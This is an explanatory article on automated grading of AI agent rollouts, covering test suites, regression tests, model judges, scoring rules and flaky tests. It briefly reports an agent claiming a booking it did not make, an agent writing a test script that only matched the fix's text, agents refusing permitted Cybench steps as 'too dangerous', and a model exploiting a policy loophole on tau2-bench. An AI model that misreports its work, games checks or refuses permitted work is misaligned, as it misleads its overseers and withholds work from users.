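# Automated grading of AI agent rollouts: tests, regression suites and model judges

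## What an automated grader is and what it grades

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads an instruction and takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file. It then reads the result and picks its next action, repeating this until it stops or hits a limit. An automated grader is a program that scores the finished attempt. Developers run agents through thousands of attempts to measure or train them, and people could read only a small fraction of the results, so developers rely on automated graders. Most of what researchers know about graders comes from coding agents, since anyone can run software and check whether it behaves as it should.

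### One coding task, from instruction to score

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gave an AI agent 18 issues (written requests for a change) from two open-source code repositories. The agent was built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. One issue, from the JavaScript library stdlib-js, was a request for a function called forEach that runs a given piece of code once for each element of an array. The function was to call the array's own forEach method if it had one, and otherwise loop through the elements itself.

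This is a *task*, meaning one problem with a starting environment and a criterion of success. The environment was a copy of the repository from just before a human developer solved the same issue. That developer's code is the *reference solution*, and the criterion of success was the six tests that came with it. One test uses forEach to add up the elements of the array 1, 2, 3, 4 and checks that the total is 10. Three more do the same with other kinds of array. METR did not show the agent any of the six tests.

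A *rollout*, also called a trial or a trajectory in some papers, is the agent's complete attempt. Its *transcript* is the log of messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results. Its *outcome* is the final state of the environment, here the repository with the agent's new code in it. METR's *grader* ran the six tests on the code without using the transcript. All six passed, so the rollout counted as a success.

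Training systems package tasks in much the same way. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, a coding task is a folder with an instruction, a description of the environment and a test script. The system copies the tests in only after the agent has stopped, runs them, and returns 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 otherwise. METR ran its tests in the environment where the agent had worked. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service for large training runs, is stricter. The trainer extracts the agent's edits as a patch and applies them to a fresh copy of the environment before testing, so nothing else the agent did in the original environment can affect the result.

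### What the agent reports and what it did

The difference between transcript and outcome matters most when an agent announces success. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may end the transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the environment's SQL database. A grader that searched the transcript for that sentence would pass an agent that wrote it without booking a flight.

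*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades customer-service agents mainly by the final state of a database. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records through a fixed set of tools. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one end state that the authors marked as correct. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but if only the return or the exchange is possible, wants whichever saves more money. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64, the two savings the customer asked about. The conversation can otherwise take any course. To make this simple check possible, the authors reworded each customer's instructions until only one end state could be right, and ran each retail task more than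 40 times to find ambiguities they had missed.

Yao and colleagues concede that a pass may not be sufficient for success. The shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that doesn't ask for it leaves the same database as one that does, so the difference appears only in the transcript.

That is an argument for grading transcripts too, but it has limits. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. It generally recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. This is compatible with the τ-bench example as long as transcript checks cover only steps that matter in themselves, such as asking before changing a customer's order.

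Transcripts can also help explain a score that seems wrong. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges in which the agent must find a hidden string of text. The grader checked only the string. When the researchers read some low-scoring rollouts, they found that the agent had in several cases declined key steps as "too dangerous" or given up halfway. An outcome grader gives zero for both refusal and inability, though the two call for quite different responses. To count the refusals, the researchers first searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few but missed others that were worded differently, and the researchers concluded that they needed a subtler method.

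### Fixed code or a language model

A *rule-based grader* uses fixed code to determine its verdict. Test runs, database comparisons and the keyword search are all rule-based. The simplest kind in OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers, is a string check that returns 1 if the answer equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the usual form is a test suite, which combines tests of the requested change with regression tests for existing behaviour that the change must not break. Rule-based graders are fast and cheap to run, and a programmer can trace an odd verdict to the line responsible. They are also brittle, because they fail correct answers in forms that the programmer did not anticipate. Many qualities that people care about, such as whether documentation is clear, are very hard to express as code.

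A *model-based grader*, or judge, uses a language model or a scoring model trained for the purpose. Usually, a developer writes a prompt containing the work and instructions for scoring it. OpenAI's sample prompt assigns 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if it is somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise. More elaborate judges work through a rubric, a written list of criteria. A judge can handle free-form text and accept a right answer in unexpected words. However, it costs more to run than code and can give different scores to the same work. Developers also have to compare its grades with human ones to find out how accurate it is.

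Rules and model judges can each grade both outcomes and transcripts. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses a judge to grade outcomes. This judge is itself an agent with tools. If the task was to export a document as a PDF, it checks that the file exists, then opens it and compares the contents with the source. Anthropic's guide sketches a set of graders for a refund request, in which fixed code checks the transcript to confirm that the agent called the identity check, refunded no more than $100 and finished within ten turns. More code confirms in the database that the refund went through, and a judge assesses whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and showed some empathy.

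Human review is the standard for checking both tests and model judges. Anthropic calls it the gold standard and recommends it for calibrating judges, and OpenAI suggests checking whether a judge ranks answers in the same order as experts did. METR did the equivalent for tests. Its reviewer looked at the forEach code that had passed all six tests and agreed that the core function worked, but found that the agent had written too few tests of its own, provided inadequate documentation and broken the project's formatting rules. The reviewer estimated that repairs would take half an hour.

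Across the 18 tasks, the agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged none of them ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests still needed 26 minutes of work on average. These figures come from a small set of tasks, an agent that is now old, and two projects with unusually strict standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers. They are better evidence that a careful reader checks for more than a test suite does than of how often today's agents fall short. Expert review is too slow to apply to every rollout in a training run.

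### The two uses of a score

Evaluators score an agent to find out what it can do, perhaps to compare it with another agent or to check that a new version has not lost an ability the old one had. The same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators run several rollouts and must decide how to combine the results. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all of three rollouts. Which figure is more appropriate depends on whether the user can tolerate a failure.

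In training, the score is a reward that changes the agent. Automated grading is now used more for training than for benchmarking. For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. An employee of one such company estimated that requests for training were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking.

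The method is called *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open language model, introduced a version of the name for a simpler form of existing practice. Developers had been rewarding language models with the output of a reward model, a second model that scores responses. For mathematics and for instructions with checkable constraints, the Tulu 3 developers replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise.

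In outline, an agent's model attempts the same task several times during training, producing different rollouts because its choices are partly random. The grader scores each rollout, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that actions from higher-scoring rollouts become more likely and actions from lower-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with more tasks. With the common algorithms that compare rollouts of the same task, the model learns only from differences within the group, so it learns nothing if every rollout passes or every one fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the current model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

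This procedure gives the model no information about why a rollout passed. If the only reward is a pass from the test suite, training makes whatever led to the pass more likely, whether it was good engineering or a lucky accident.

Projects often use graders for both training and evaluation. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), each task's checks run at the end of every rollout to supply the reward, and the researchers then measure the trained agent on separate benchmarks. OpenAI built a single set of graders for both purposes, though it is now retiring the product. Grading mistakes are harder to correct after training than after evaluation, because an evaluator can fix a faulty test and score the saved outcomes again, while a trained model has already learned from the wrong scores.

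### Two kinds of error, and what counts as truth

A grader that gives only a pass or a fail can be wrong in two ways.

| | The work is correct | The work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts** | True positive | **False positive**: wrong work passes |
| **Grader rejects** | **False negative**: correct work fails | True negative |

Both errors are common in published benchmarks. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of six benchmarks' official graders, which found errors of both kinds, with more on the lenient side. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the hand-written checks for 36 of 106 tasks still gave full marks to the reference solution after the auditors removed one block of its changes. In MCP-Atlas, a single judge grades everything, and it rejected a correct paraphrase in 47 of 500 tasks.

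Sorting results into the table's columns requires knowing whether the work is correct. An agent's work is correct if it is what the task-giver wanted, which no grader observes directly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, starts from the premise that tests, rubrics and reward models all approximate human intent, and that people often cannot state their intent in full until they see a result that violates it. In the forEach task, for example, the agent's function returned the array after going through it, while the human developer's returned nothing. The instruction does not mention a return value, and none of the six tests checks one. METR's reviewer saw both versions side by side and could not tell from the instruction which behaviour was right.

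A larger example comes from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A distressed customer asks an airline's agent to change a basic economy booking. The airline's policy forbids this, and the grader counts a refusal as the correct response. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy lets any passenger change cabin and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights. It proposed upgrading the ticket first and then moving the flight, and the grader marked this as a failure.

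*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's launch announcement, calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". In the system card, which reports the model's tests, Anthropic calls it "a policy-compliant path to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". The grader's verdict was a false negative if the airline would have been glad to sell the upgrade, but correct if the airline meant to stop such changes altogether. Neither the database nor the transcript shows which is true, and the airline is fictional, so nobody can ask it. Anthropic advised against using the airline tasks to compare models. It also found that the model stopped using the loophole once the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a changed booking.

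## How tests and regression suites score a finished rollout

The maintainers of a real software project have often shown what they wanted by accepting a developer's fix for a reported issue, along with tests for that fix. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) introduced a procedure for turning such an accepted change into a grader. Most later coding benchmarks and training sets use variations of this procedure.

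### From a merged change to labelled tests

A pull request is a developer's proposal to change a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 93,000 of them from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that the project's maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that edited at least one test file.

A script then splits each change in two. Edits to files whose path contains a word such as "test" go into a test patch (a patch is a file that lists lines to add and remove), and all other edits become the reference solution. The issue text becomes the instruction, without any comments posted after the developer's first commit, because those comments might describe the fix. The script also restores the repository to the commit the developer started from, which still contains the bug.

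To label the tests, the script installs this old version, applies the test patch and runs the tests. It then applies the reference solution and runs them again. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is fail-to-pass, and checks the requested change. A test that passes both times is pass-to-pass, and checks that existing behaviour still works. The grader ignores tests that fail both times and tests that the reference solution breaks.

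Many candidates are removed at this stage. Some don't install, and others have no fail-to-pass test, so their tests can't distinguish a solved task from an unsolved one. Tasks whose first run produced an import or attribute error were also removed, because this often means that the tests call a function that the fix introduced. An agent that had read only the issue would have to guess the function's name. The 2,294 remaining tasks have a median of one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

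One of these tasks comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a model called HuberRegressor crashed when given true/false values, although the library's LinearRegression converted such values to numbers. The only fail-to-pass test, test_huber_bool, covers this case. Nine other tests of HuberRegressor pass before and after the fix and serve as regression tests.

### Running the hidden tests

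In the 2023 experiments, a language model received the issue and some of the code and wrote a patch in a single response. Today's agents edit the repository directly, and the surrounding software extracts their edits as a patch. In both cases the test patch stays hidden, though an agent can read and run any tests that were already in the repository. Grading then goes as follows:

1. Restore the repository to its starting commit and install it.
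2. Apply the hidden test patch.
3. Apply the agent's patch. If it doesn't apply, try to repair its formatting. If that fails too, the score is 0.
4. Run every test in the files that the test patch touches, and save the log.
5. Parse the log into a pass or a fail for each named test. Projects print their results differently, so each needs its own parser.
6. Check that every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test appears in the log as passed. A missing test counts as a failure.

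Without the rule about missing tests, the grader would check only for failures, and a patch that crashed the test run halfway through would score better than one that let it finish.

These steps don't compare the agent's code with the reference solution. For the HuberRegressor task, Claude 2 wrote a new function to convert the data, while the reference solution used an option in the library's existing validation function. All ten tests passed, so the task counted as resolved. Jimenez and colleagues considered the reference solution cleaner, but that has no effect on the score.

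Because of the fourth step, the grader runs only the test files that the original developer edited, so its regression tests may be a small part of the project's full suite. If Claude 2's patch had broken an unrelated part of scikit-learn, these ten tests would not have shown it.

Even so, the regression tests change a fair number of verdicts. In one experiment the researchers gave Claude 2 the files that needed editing, and 1,078 of its patches applied. Of these, 136 passed every fail-to-pass test, but 26 of those broke at least one regression test. Without the regression tests, the count of resolved tasks would have been 136 instead of 110, or 24% higher. Another 456 patches broke existing behaviour without completing the fix. Claude 2 solved under 5% of the tasks and is long obsolete, so these proportions don't describe current agents.

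### One broken test out of 215

Suppose a task has 3 fail-to-pass tests and 212 pass-to-pass tests, and an agent's patch fails only one pass-to-pass test. Jimenez and colleagues call this outcome "Breaking Resolved", meaning that the patch resolves the issue but breaks something else. SWE-bench requires every test to pass, so the patch scores 0, even though it passes 214 of the 215 tests (0.995).

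The second number is close to 1 mostly because the untouched repository already passes 212 of the 215 tests, so an agent that does nothing scores 0.986. Completing the whole task can add only the remaining 0.014.

The regression tests can be left out of the fraction. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a comparison of the software that surrounds a coding model, reports both the all-or-nothing result and the share of fail-to-pass tests that a patch fixes. Doing nothing scores 0 on this second measure, but breaking regression tests doesn't lower the score, so the patch in the example gets a 1.

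*SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining code over many changes, keeps both kinds of test and measures how much of the gap the agent closed. Suppose that *s* tests pass at the start, *e* pass once the agent has finished, and *t* pass with the target code. Then the score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e - s}{t - s} & \text{when } e \ge s, \\[2ex] \dfrac{e - s}{s} & \text{when } e < s. \end{cases}$$

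An agent that makes the code worse gets a negative score, down to −1 if it breaks every test that used to pass. In the example, the agent fixed three failing tests and broke one that had passed, so it closed 2/3 of the gap. The formula weights fixes and breakages equally, which not every maintainer would accept.

Under gated scoring, any regression cancels the credit for fixes. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent by the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, but gives it 0 if any pass-to-pass test fails.

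With weighted scoring, the developer decides how much each group of tests counts. In the version Anthropic describes, a task has several graders, and their combined score must reach a threshold. If the two groups of tests each count for half, the patch in the example scores 0.998 and clears almost any threshold. Failing one of the 212 regression tests lowers the score by about 0.002, whether that test covers the login page or the format of a date.

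The table applies these rules to three patches for the same task.

| Scoring rule | Fixes 3 of 3, breaks 1 | Fixes 2 of 3, breaks none | Changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraction of all tests | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.986 |
| Fraction of fail-to-pass tests | 1 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Weighted, half for each group | 0.998 | 0.833 | 0.5 |
| Share of the gap closed | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
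| Gated on regression tests | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |

All-or-nothing scoring is the easiest to interpret, since a maintainer also has to accept or reject a change, but it can't separate agents that rarely finish. In each SWE-EVO task, an agent has to take a project from one release to the next, with an average of 874 tests per task. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b each resolved one task out of 48, or 2.08%. Under the gated score, GPT-4.1 got 4.65% and gpt-oss-120b still got 2.08%, so only GPT-4.1 earned credit on tasks it didn't finish. The difference is little more than one task's worth of credit, and Le and colleagues advise against reading much into small gaps on a benchmark this size.

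Gating also relies heavily on the regression tests being reliable. A SWE-EVO task has 793 of them on average, and a single flaky one can remove all credit for a good patch. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer gate to choose among several patches for the same issue. It keeps the patches that pass the most regression tests, then ranks those by how many newly written tests they pass. A regression test that fails for every candidate therefore eliminates none of them.

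Fractional scores make more sense when there is no existing behaviour to protect. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, with a median of 770 tests each. At first, a dummy program passed an average of 18.5% of the generated tests, because many checked little more than whether the program exited normally. An automatic check for weak assertions reduced this to 3.7%, and the researchers then deleted the tests the dummy still passed, so that a program that does nothing would score zero.

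ProgramBench's main metric counts a task as solved only if every test passes. Yang and colleagues report the fraction of tests passed only as a secondary measure for comparing models, and warn that one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. A rebuilt database that failed only the tests for saving data would score high on the secondary measure but be useless. In Yang and colleagues' May 2026 experiments, no model fully solved any task, so they also counted tasks as "almost" solved when at least 95% of the tests passed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, almost solved 3% of tasks. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) later trained a model that almost solved 21.5%.

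### Producing graders in bulk

Jimenez and colleagues worked out by hand how to install each version of each project. That is feasible for 12 projects but not for the tens of thousands that a large training run can draw on, so newer pipelines use agents for this.

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from merged pull requests, as SWE-bench does. A language model separates the fix from the tests. An agent then installs the project and writes a script that runs either the developer's tests or, if those are hard to run alone, a new test that the agent writes. The script's exit code determines whether the code passes. The agent also has two tools that switch the repository between its buggy and fixed states, and the pipeline accepts a script only if it fails in the buggy state and passes in the fixed one. Otherwise, the agent sees the result and tries again. On a held-out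 set of pull requests, this loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

A script can meet that condition without running the project. For one bug in a Scala project, the agent wrote a script that searched the source file for the text of the fix. It would have passed any patch containing that text, even if the code didn't work, and failed a correct fix written differently. The pipeline therefore also has a language model read each script and reject those that only match text. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the builder, 85% of 320 pull requests yielded a script that told the two states apart, and 78% yielded one that also passed the model's check.

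The finished collection has 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 repositories. As *The Verification Horizon* points out, its acceptance check doesn't establish that the tests match the instruction. The check also doesn't require any regression tests, so a script that runs only one new test would satisfy it. A single exit code also leaves no record of which tests failed.

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, adding bugs to a project whose tests already pass. Some bugs come from a language model that rewrites a function, with or without an instruction to introduce a mistake. Others come from a program that makes random changes, such as removing a condition or swapping an operator, or from undoing an old pull request. The pipeline runs the test suite after each change and keeps the bug only if at least one previously passing test now fails. The tests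 that now fail become the fail-to-pass tests, and a language model writes a matching issue.

The method produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work. About half of the candidate bugs broke a test. The others were either harmless or lay in code that no test covered, so a project's untested parts never produce tasks. The method also reuses public tests, which makes it better suited to training than to evaluation.

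Artificial bugs may differ from the ones developers make. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on successful rollouts from each type of task and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. The model resolved the most tasks (9.2%) after training on undone pull requests. The results for rewritten functions (8.8%) and random changes (8.6%) were within the margin of error, but bugs that a language model was asked to introduce gave only 5.7%. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to make synthetic bugs more realistic by training the bug-writing model on real fixes in reverse.

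R2E-Gym and CodeMidas depend less on what developers have already written. R2E-Gym, by Jain and colleagues, builds tasks from individual commits, many of which have no issue and no tests. Where tests are missing, the pipeline generates some that fail before the commit and pass after it. A language model then writes the issue, using the failing tests to make the description specific. The pipeline produced more than 8,100 tasks. A model trained on 400 rollouts from synthetic issues solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.0% for one trained on 400 rollouts from real issues.

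The CodeMidas pipeline needs only source code. An agent picks a working feature, deletes its core and writes a description of what the feature should do. To write the tests, it runs the original code on a range of inputs and records the results. The original code is both the reference solution and the source of the expected results, so the tests could easily demand accidental details of its behaviour. A reviewing agent therefore checks the tests for anything the description doesn't require. For example, if the description specifies only that a function must raise a certain type of error, the tests may check the type but not the wording of the message.

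Ye and colleagues then run each task's tests in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in both runs on the stripped code and pass in all four on the original, which also screens out some unstable tests. Other agents attempt the task, partly to look for leftover copies of the deleted code and partly so that a reviewer can compare the test results with its own verdicts. The pipeline keeps only tasks that a strong model solves some of the time.

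After cleaning and filtering, 5,545 tasks remained. This work seems to have helped, since training on a random 3,000 of them gave better results on three benchmarks than training on about 8,000 tasks that had skipped both steps. The reward is all or nothing, as in SWE-Universe, although benchmark designers pay a lot of attention to partial credit.

### Checking the end state outside code repositories

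An agent that books flights or changes settings leaves no code to test, but it does change something that a program can inspect. In τ-bench, the annotation for each task lists the changes to the database that a correct agent would make. The tools that make these changes are deterministic, so the list determines the expected database exactly. Yao and colleagues define the reward as

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

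where the first term is 1 if the final database matches the expected one and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Since the terms are multiplied, each acts as a gate on the other.

The tools block some violations of the shop's or airline's policy, such as paying with a card that isn't in the customer's profile. Others get through but show up in the database. For example, the airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, and the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for. If it gets the number wrong, the booking record is wrong and the comparison fails. The grader misses only violations that leave no trace in the records, such as skipping a confirmation.

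Agents that operate a whole computer can change many more things, so one comparison isn't enough. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of tasks done with mouse and keyboard, has 134 evaluation scripts and 302 starting states. According to Anthropic, the scripts inspect files, application settings, database contents and user interface elements. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks in a web browser, the grader checks the address and contents of the page the agent reached. If the task was to place an order, it also checks the site's backend for the order, because a confirmation page alone doesn't prove the order exists.

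*DevicesWorld* (2026) uses both all-or-nothing and partial credit to score tasks that span Android phones, Linux computers and smart-home equipment. A task succeeds only if every required condition holds at the end, and a separate mean score gives the share of conditions met.

Graders can also check whether the agent used particular tools. In a made-up task from Anthropic's guide, an agent must fix a login system that accepts empty passwords. Two tests confirm that the system now rejects empty and missing passwords, and a state check looks for a blocked attempt in the security log. Another check requires the agent to have read a file in the authentication folder, used the edit tool and run the tests.

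That last check is much easier to fail by accident. An agent could find the faulty line with a text search and fix it with a shell command, without ever calling the required tools. The same grader could also start failing good work if the developers renamed the edit tool. To be fair, a path check has to anticipate every valid route an agent might take, while a result check only has to specify the correct outcome. In τ-bench, the correct database stays the same each time an agent repeats a task, but the route varies because the simulated customer words things differently and the agent looks up different records in response.

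The presence of a required tool call also proves little, since an agent can run the tests and ignore the output. Anthropic includes the tool checks to show the range of options, and notes that in practice coding evaluations usually rely on unit tests and a judge for code quality.

Result checks also take work, because somebody has to make sure the expected end state is the only acceptable one. For instance, if the instructions for a τ-bench customer left out the preferred payment method, two correct rollouts could leave the database in different states, and the grader would fail one of them.

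### Regression suites made of tasks

The regression tests discussed so far, such as pass-to-pass tests, check whether an agent broke the software it changed. Developers of agents also use "regression suite" to mean a set of whole tasks that the agent has solved before. They rerun the suite whenever they change the agent, for example by giving it a new model, prompt or tool, to check whether it can still solve those tasks.

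Anthropic contrasts regression suites with capability suites, which measure what an agent can't yet do reliably. A capability suite should start with a low pass rate, leaving room to improve. A regression suite's pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a drop suggests that something needs repair. The makers of Descript, a video editor with a built-in agent, run one of each.

As an agent improves, it comes to solve many tasks in its capability suite nearly every time, and those tasks no longer help to compare versions. On SWE-bench Verified, the best scores rose from 40% to over 80% in a year. Anthropic suggests moving tasks that the agent nearly always solves to the regression suite, where a high pass rate is the goal.

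A regression suite's pass rate can fall short of 100% even when nothing has changed, because agents vary from run to run. If a suite has 50 tasks and the agent solves each of them 98% of the time, about 64% of runs of the full suite will include at least one failure. A developer who sees a single failure should therefore run that task several more times before blaming the latest change.

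## Why a deterministic grader can still give different scores

A rule-based grader runs the same code on every rollout, yet a developer who evaluates an agent twice rarely gets the same score. Some of the difference comes from the agent, which acts differently each time. Some comes from tests that pass on one run and fail on the next, even though the code hasn't changed. The machine matters too, because a rollout that runs out of memory or time might have succeeded on a bigger or faster one. (A model judge adds variation of its own.)

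### The same agent, run again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight models in two agent frameworks on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeated each setup ten times, at two settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The gap between the highest and lowest of a setup's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature 0 a model should always pick the most likely word, but the scores still varied about as much, because rounding errors on parallel hardware can change which word is picked when two are almost equally likely.

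Small differences grow over a long rollout. In one task from the web framework Django, two rollouts at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens (word fragments). Then the agent planned to "search for" a class in one and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first rollout, it searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that one agent scored 0 and 0.679 on the same task from identical starting states.

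Evaluators summarise repeated rollouts with two measures. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* rollouts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. For the agent in Anthropic's example, which succeeds 75% of the time, the values over three rollouts are

$$\text{pass@}3 = 1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}3 = 0.75^3 \approx 42\%.$$

For a whole benchmark, evaluators compute each measure per task and then average. If a task has *m* rollouts and *c* of them succeeded, the estimates are

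$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

Pass@*k* is the share of all possible groups of *k* rollouts that contain at least one success, and pass^*k* is the share that contain only successes. With 7 successes in 10 rollouts, for example, 35 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 29%.

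Putting the benchmark's average success rate into the simpler formula gives badly wrong answers. In one setup, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%, because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

### Tests that pass and fail on the same code

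A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code. Test order is a common cause, because a test may rely on a file that another test leaves behind and fail if it runs first. A test that gives a server half a second to reply may fail on a busy machine. A test that uses random inputs occasionally gets one that its author didn't allow for. Other tests contact outside websites, and *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that some SWE-bench Verified tasks from the Python library Requests fail intermittently because external test addresses don't respond.

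Dates and dependencies instead tend to cause failures that rerunning the test doesn't fix. A test that uses a certificate valid until 2025 fails every time after that. If the installation script fetches the newest version of a library, a new release can break a task that nobody has touched.

Failure rates that are negligible for one test add up over a large suite. Suppose a task has 400 regression tests, and each fails spuriously 0.05% of the time, independently of the others. A correct solution passes them all with probability 0.9995^400, or about 82%, so all-or-nothing scoring rejects about 18% of correct solutions. With 793 regression tests, the average in SWE-EVO, it would reject 33%. Rejecting only 1% with 400 tests would require each test to fail spuriously no more than once in about 40,000 runs.

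*AgentAssay* (2026) cites earlier research finding that 2–16% of test failures in large software projects are flaky. That is a share of failures, not of tests, and benchmark builders screen out many unstable tests beforehand. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) found very little flakiness on SWE-bench Verified. They used saved patches from 1,929 archived evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own coding agent. They graded each patch three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of a core. Only two patches got inconsistent verdicts, both on the same task.

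Changes to the environment affected more verdicts. In 23 cases (1.2%), all six new runs gave the same verdict, but it differed from the archived one. Seven of these followed a revision to the list of required tests. Nine came from tests that fetch a web page, which the researchers' isolated containers couldn't reach. The other seven remain unexplained and didn't recur on a second machine. When Ding and colleagues switched to rebuilt containers, 16 majority verdicts changed, and in half of those cases pytest, the test framework, also ran or completed the suite differently. The best version of the agent stayed in first place throughout, but it led the runner-up by 13 tasks out of about 200, and a smaller lead could have been reversed.

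Training sets get less scrutiny than popular benchmarks. In *Scaling Agentic RL*, Prime Intellect, which sells training infrastructure, describes its checks on several public sets. It dropped 56 of the 4,578 tasks in R2E-Gym (1.2%), mostly because their tests were sensitive to timing or the network. It also cut SWE-rebench V2 from 32,079 tasks to 6,275, but that reduction isn't a measure of flakiness because the removed tasks include those in languages whose containers didn't work at all.

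Drift can be a bigger problem for tasks that install software while they run. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, such as building a program from source or training a model. Its makers reviewed it extensively before release, but within months Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues found 28 tasks that needed repair, 12 of them because something outside the task had changed (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026).

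The usual remedies all have costs:

- **Pinned containers** fix the version of every dependency and often block the network. They can also reject valid solutions that need a different version. On a few tasks chosen to expose this problem, Ding and colleagues tried an offline grader that held only the reference solution's dependencies. It failed 6 of 15 patches that the official grader had accepted, and all six passed once their own dependencies were available.
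- **Repeated runs of the reference solution** can reveal flaky tests and drift before anyone scores an agent, but they use a lot of computing time and miss rare failures. Ye and colleagues ran the original code four times for each CodeMidas task. A task with the 400 tests described above would pass all four runs 45% of the time.
- **Quarantine** means ignoring a flaky test's result or dropping the task. Agents can then break whatever the test covered without losing credit. Dropping tasks also changes what a training set teaches: most of Prime Intellect's exclusions from R2E-Gym involved two networking libraries.
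- **Reruns of failed tests** are cheap. One rerun would cut the 18% loss to about 0.01% if failures were independent, but a website that is down will probably still be down a minute later. Reruns also help code with intermittent bugs. A patch that makes a test fail half the time would pass 75% of the time instead of 50%.

### Memory, time limits and the machine

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment in which the same Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. In the strictest, each container had exactly the memory and processing power listed for its task, and the system killed any container that went over. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher in the loosest setting, which had no cap.

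Tripling the resource limits reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, since most of the rollouts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits entirely reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because the extra resources let the agent use methods that hadn't been possible before. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing several large data-science libraries. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

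Anthropic recommends guaranteeing a container a set amount of memory and killing it only above a separate, higher limit, so that a brief spike doesn't end the rollout. Memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times as much raised the score by 1.54 points.

Time limits can matter even more. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed rollouts had run out of time. The share varied by harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. It was 18% with Gemini CLI and 68% with Claude Code, although the two ran different sets of models. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. With 32 times as much time, most of that gap disappeared, so Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower.

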